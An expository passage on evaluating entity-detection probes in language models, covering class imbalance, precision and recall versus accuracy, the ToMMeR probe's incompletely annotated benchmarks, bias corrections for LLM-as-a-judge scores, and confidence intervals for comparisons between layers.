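Suppose a researcher tests 100 local probes on 1,000 texts, with one query per text. Each text mentions ten objects, and the queried box holds 1.3 objects on average, so 1,300 of the 100,000 decisions have the label "present". The researcher compares a weak set of probes, a good set and the always-absent rule.

| | Always absent | Weak probes | Good probes |
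|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 390 | 1,040 |
| Misses | 1,300 | 910 | 260 |
| False alarms, mentioned objects | 0 | 310 | 230 |
| False alarms, unmentioned objects | 0 | 600 | 30 |
| Correct rejections, mentioned objects | 8,700 | 8,390 | 8,470 |
| Correct rejections, unmentioned objects | 90,000 | 89,400 | 89,970 |
| Accuracy, all objects (1.3% present) | 98.7% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy, mentioned objects (13% present) | 87.0% | 87.8% | 95.1% |
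| Recall, either set | 0% | 30% | 80% |
| Precision, all objects | undefined | 30% | 80% |
| Precision, mentioned objects | undefined | 56% | 82% |
| F1, mentioned objects | 0 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

A note under the table could cover the remaining items: "We trained the probes with inverse-frequency class weights, chose one threshold per probe to maximise F1 on separate development texts, and pooled the counts over all 100 probes."

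The weak probes miss seven of every ten objects in the box, and over all objects, seven of every ten of their reports are wrong. Recall and precision make these errors clear, but accuracy does not, because the weak probes score only half a point below the always-absent rule over all objects and slightly above it over mentioned objects. A paper that reported only the 87.8% accuracy over mentioned objects could truthfully say that its probes beat the best constant answer.

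Precision over mentioned objects looks respectable at 56%, but it leaves out 600 of the 910 false alarms, because they are about objects that the text never names. The number of reports doesn't reveal the false alarms either, because both sets of probes answer "present" 1,300 times, which is the correct number.

The weak probes have higher precision than the 13% obtained by reporting every named object, so they extract some information about location. They don't extract enough to support the claim that the activations hold the contents of the box.

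If all decisions were independent, the 95% Wilson intervals for recall would run from 28% to 33% for the weak probes and from 78% to 82% for the good ones. The totals in the table don't show whether errors cluster within texts, so the researcher needs the counts for each text. Suppose 750 texts have one present object, 200 have two and 50 have three, and the weak probes either find all the present objects in a text or miss them all. The margin of error for their recall would grow from 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points. The effect could be larger with several queries per text.

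This pseudocode produces the scores and the intervals:

For the set of objects it scores, a study of entity probes should report how many of the probe's decisions were hits (H), misses (M), false alarms (F) and correct rejections (R). With n = H + M + F + R, it should also report the prevalence, (H + M)/n, the accuracy of always answering "absent", (F + R)/n, and the probe's accuracy, (H + R)/n. It should report recall as H/(H + M) and precision as H/(H + F), or list precision as undefined if the probe never answers "present".

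for scored_set in [all objects, mentioned objects]:
    print score(test_texts, scored_set)
    repeat 2000 times:
        sample = draw as many whole texts as in test_texts, with replacement
        store recall and precision from score(sample, scored_set)
    print the middle 95% of the stored values
```

### ToMMeR and incomplete annotation

The program that writes each box text also records where every object is, so the labels are complete. Ordinary text has no such record. Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a probe called *ToMMeR* to find mentions of entities in text, using the early layers of a language model. They report a recall of 93% across 13 datasets and a precision of more than 90%, as judged by another language model.

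ToMMeR has fewer than 300,000 trainable parameters. It takes the activations from one layer (layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B in the main version) and scores every stretch of up to 25 tokens for whether it is a mention. A text of 100 tokens has 2,200 such stretches, and only a few are mentions, so the labels are as imbalanced as in the box experiment. Morand and colleagues also used class weights to balance them in training.

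ToMMeR found 92.6% of the mentions labeled in the datasets, but its precision against those labels was only 23.2%. The labels cover only certain kinds of entity. The NCBI Disease corpus, for example, labels only disease names, so a correctly detected gene or hospital counts as a false alarm. ToMMeR's precision there was 12.7%, with a recall of 91.9%. Many datasets also skip mentions inside longer mentions, such as a city's name inside the name of a university.

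Out of 1,000 stretches of text that ToMMeR reports, about 232 have a label. Each of the other 768 could be an error or a real mention that the annotators weren't told to mark, so true precision could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. Missing labels affect recall less because it uses only the labelled mentions. But recall therefore covers only the kinds of entity that the annotators looked for, and ToMMeR might do worse on other kinds.

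To estimate precision, Morand and colleagues asked the language model gpt-4.1-mini whether each of about 10,000 reported stretches of text was an entity under a broad definition from Wikipedia. They did this for two datasets, MultiNERD (Wikipedia and news) and GENIA (biomedical abstracts). gpt-4.1-mini accepted 92.8% of the stretches from MultiNERD and 92.3% of those from GENIA.

Recall against the accepted stretches, used as a new set of labels, was 71% for MultiNERD and 68% for GENIA, far below 93%. The headline figures combine recall on one set of labels with precision on another. Even 71% and 68% may be too high, because the candidates came from a version of ToMMeR, and the judge did not assess mentions that this version missed.

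The judged precision was still worth measuring, because recall alone would have made two smaller versions of the probe look slightly better than the main one. Morand and colleagues built these versions to read the model's attention components instead of the residual stream.

| Version | Adjustable weights | Recall, datasets' labels | Precision, datasets' labels | Precision, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
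| Main version | 264,198 | 92.6% | 23.2% | 92.5% |
| Reads attention queries and keys | 165,894 | 94.4% | 17.6% | 78.8% |
| Reads attention scores | 2,279 | 94.3% | 9.8% | 44.2% |

The three versions rank in the same order by precision on the incomplete labels as they do according to the judge. Precision on incomplete labels can therefore still help compare probes, even when the values themselves are meaningless.

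### What a model judge adds in uncertainty

A model judge makes two kinds of error, accepting stretches that are not entities and rejecting some that are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors bias the share that the judge accepts:

expected judged share = true share × (share of good items accepted) + (1 − true share) × (share of bad items accepted)

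If a judge accepts 90% of good items and 30% of bad ones, a probe with a true precision of 50% will have a measured precision of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. With the same judge, a true precision of 95% would be measured as 87%, so the judge's errors can make precision look higher or lower than it is.

Researchers can correct for the bias by having people label some of the same items. One method, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is prediction-powered inference:

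corrected share = judged share − average of (judge's answer − human answer)

In Morand and colleagues' study, people labelled 600 stretches of text from GENIA. The judge accepted 80 that people rejected and rejected 49 that people accepted, so its bias was (80 − 49)/600, or 5.2 percentage points. Subtracting this bias lowers the estimated precision from 92.3% to 87.1%. For MultiNERD, the same correction with 1,200 human labels gives 90.8%. The combined estimate is 89.5%, just under the 90% in the headline.

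The correction also widens the interval. If the judge were always right, 10,000 judged stretches would give GENIA's precision to within about half a point. After the correction, the margin is about 3.7 points, nearly all of it because there are only 600 human labels. Running the judge on another 100,000 stretches would hardly narrow it. A study should therefore report the number of human labels beside the judged precision. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software library for such corrections, sets a minimum of 15 human labels because, with very few, the method can do worse than using the human labels alone.

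A study should also report a baseline for the agreement between judge and people. In Morand and colleagues' study, the judge, gpt-4.1-mini, agreed with people on 91.5% of the MultiNERD stretches and 78.5% of the GENIA ones. They also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and can be used to calculate that people accepted about 90.6% of the MultiNERD stretches and 80.5% of the GENIA ones. A judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with people at those same rates, so on GENIA it would have agreed with them more often than gpt-4.1-mini did. By the same calculation, gpt-4.1-mini rejected only about a third of the GENIA stretches that people rejected.

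The GENIA estimate has a further problem. The judge seems to have accepted about 86% of the stretches that people labelled, but 92.3% of the full sample. If the labelled stretches were harder than the rest, the bias measured on them may not apply to the others, and Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can then go wrong. The human labels alone would give a precision of about 80%. ToMMeR's precision on GENIA is probably between 80% and 90%, which is still far above the figure from the original labels.

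### One number for comparing layers or models

Nobody can choose among 40 layers by reading 40 tables, so researchers need a single number to rank them. Anglin accepts summary metrics such as F1 for this purpose but warns that they give less information about the errors a classifier makes. An F1 of 0.60 could come from 60% recall and 60% precision, or from 43% recall and 100% precision.

A study of entity probes can reasonably plot F1 for the label "present" at each layer, pooled over mentioned objects. Each layer needs its own thresholds, chosen on development texts. Otherwise, the curve may partly reflect which layers happened to have well-placed thresholds. The plot should include a horizontal line for the F1 of always answering "present", which is 0.23 in the invented example. The caption should give the prevalence, along with recall and precision at the layer the study discusses further.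 F1 scores are comparable across layers because all layers share the same test texts, but they aren't comparable across papers with different prevalences.

Plotting a baseline can reveal problems with the metric itself. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model's vectors for different mentions of the same person or place form a separate cluster. Their F1 combines two scores, one similar to precision and one similar to recall. When they calculated it for random vectors, it was almost zero with few dimensions but nearly perfect with many. They therefore reduced all vectors to 20 dimensions before comparing layers, and found that F1 peaked about a fifth of the way through the models. Without the random baseline, readers could have mistaken a high F1 on the full vectors for evidence about the language model.

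Morand and colleagues plot recall, precision and F1 together for all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The three curves are easy to read and show whether a drop in F1 comes from more misses or more false alarms. For one model with a few dozen layers, plotting all three is better than plotting F1 alone, but a single curve is more useful when a figure also compares several models.

Small differences between layers need an interval for the difference, not just one for each layer. Because the probes at both layers see the same texts, a text that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between two scores A and B as

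SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If recall at each of two layers has a standard error of 1.1 points and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the 95% margin for the difference is 1.7 points. Ignoring the correlation would give 3.0 points and could hide a real difference. For F1, a researcher can account for the correlation by repeatedly resampling the texts, scoring both layers on each resample and recording the difference.

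The highest of 40 scores is likely to be high partly by luck. Choosing the layer on development texts and reporting its score on test texts avoids this bias. A study that makes claims about many pairs of layers should also correct for the number of comparisons, which *evalci* does automatically for every pair of models it compares.
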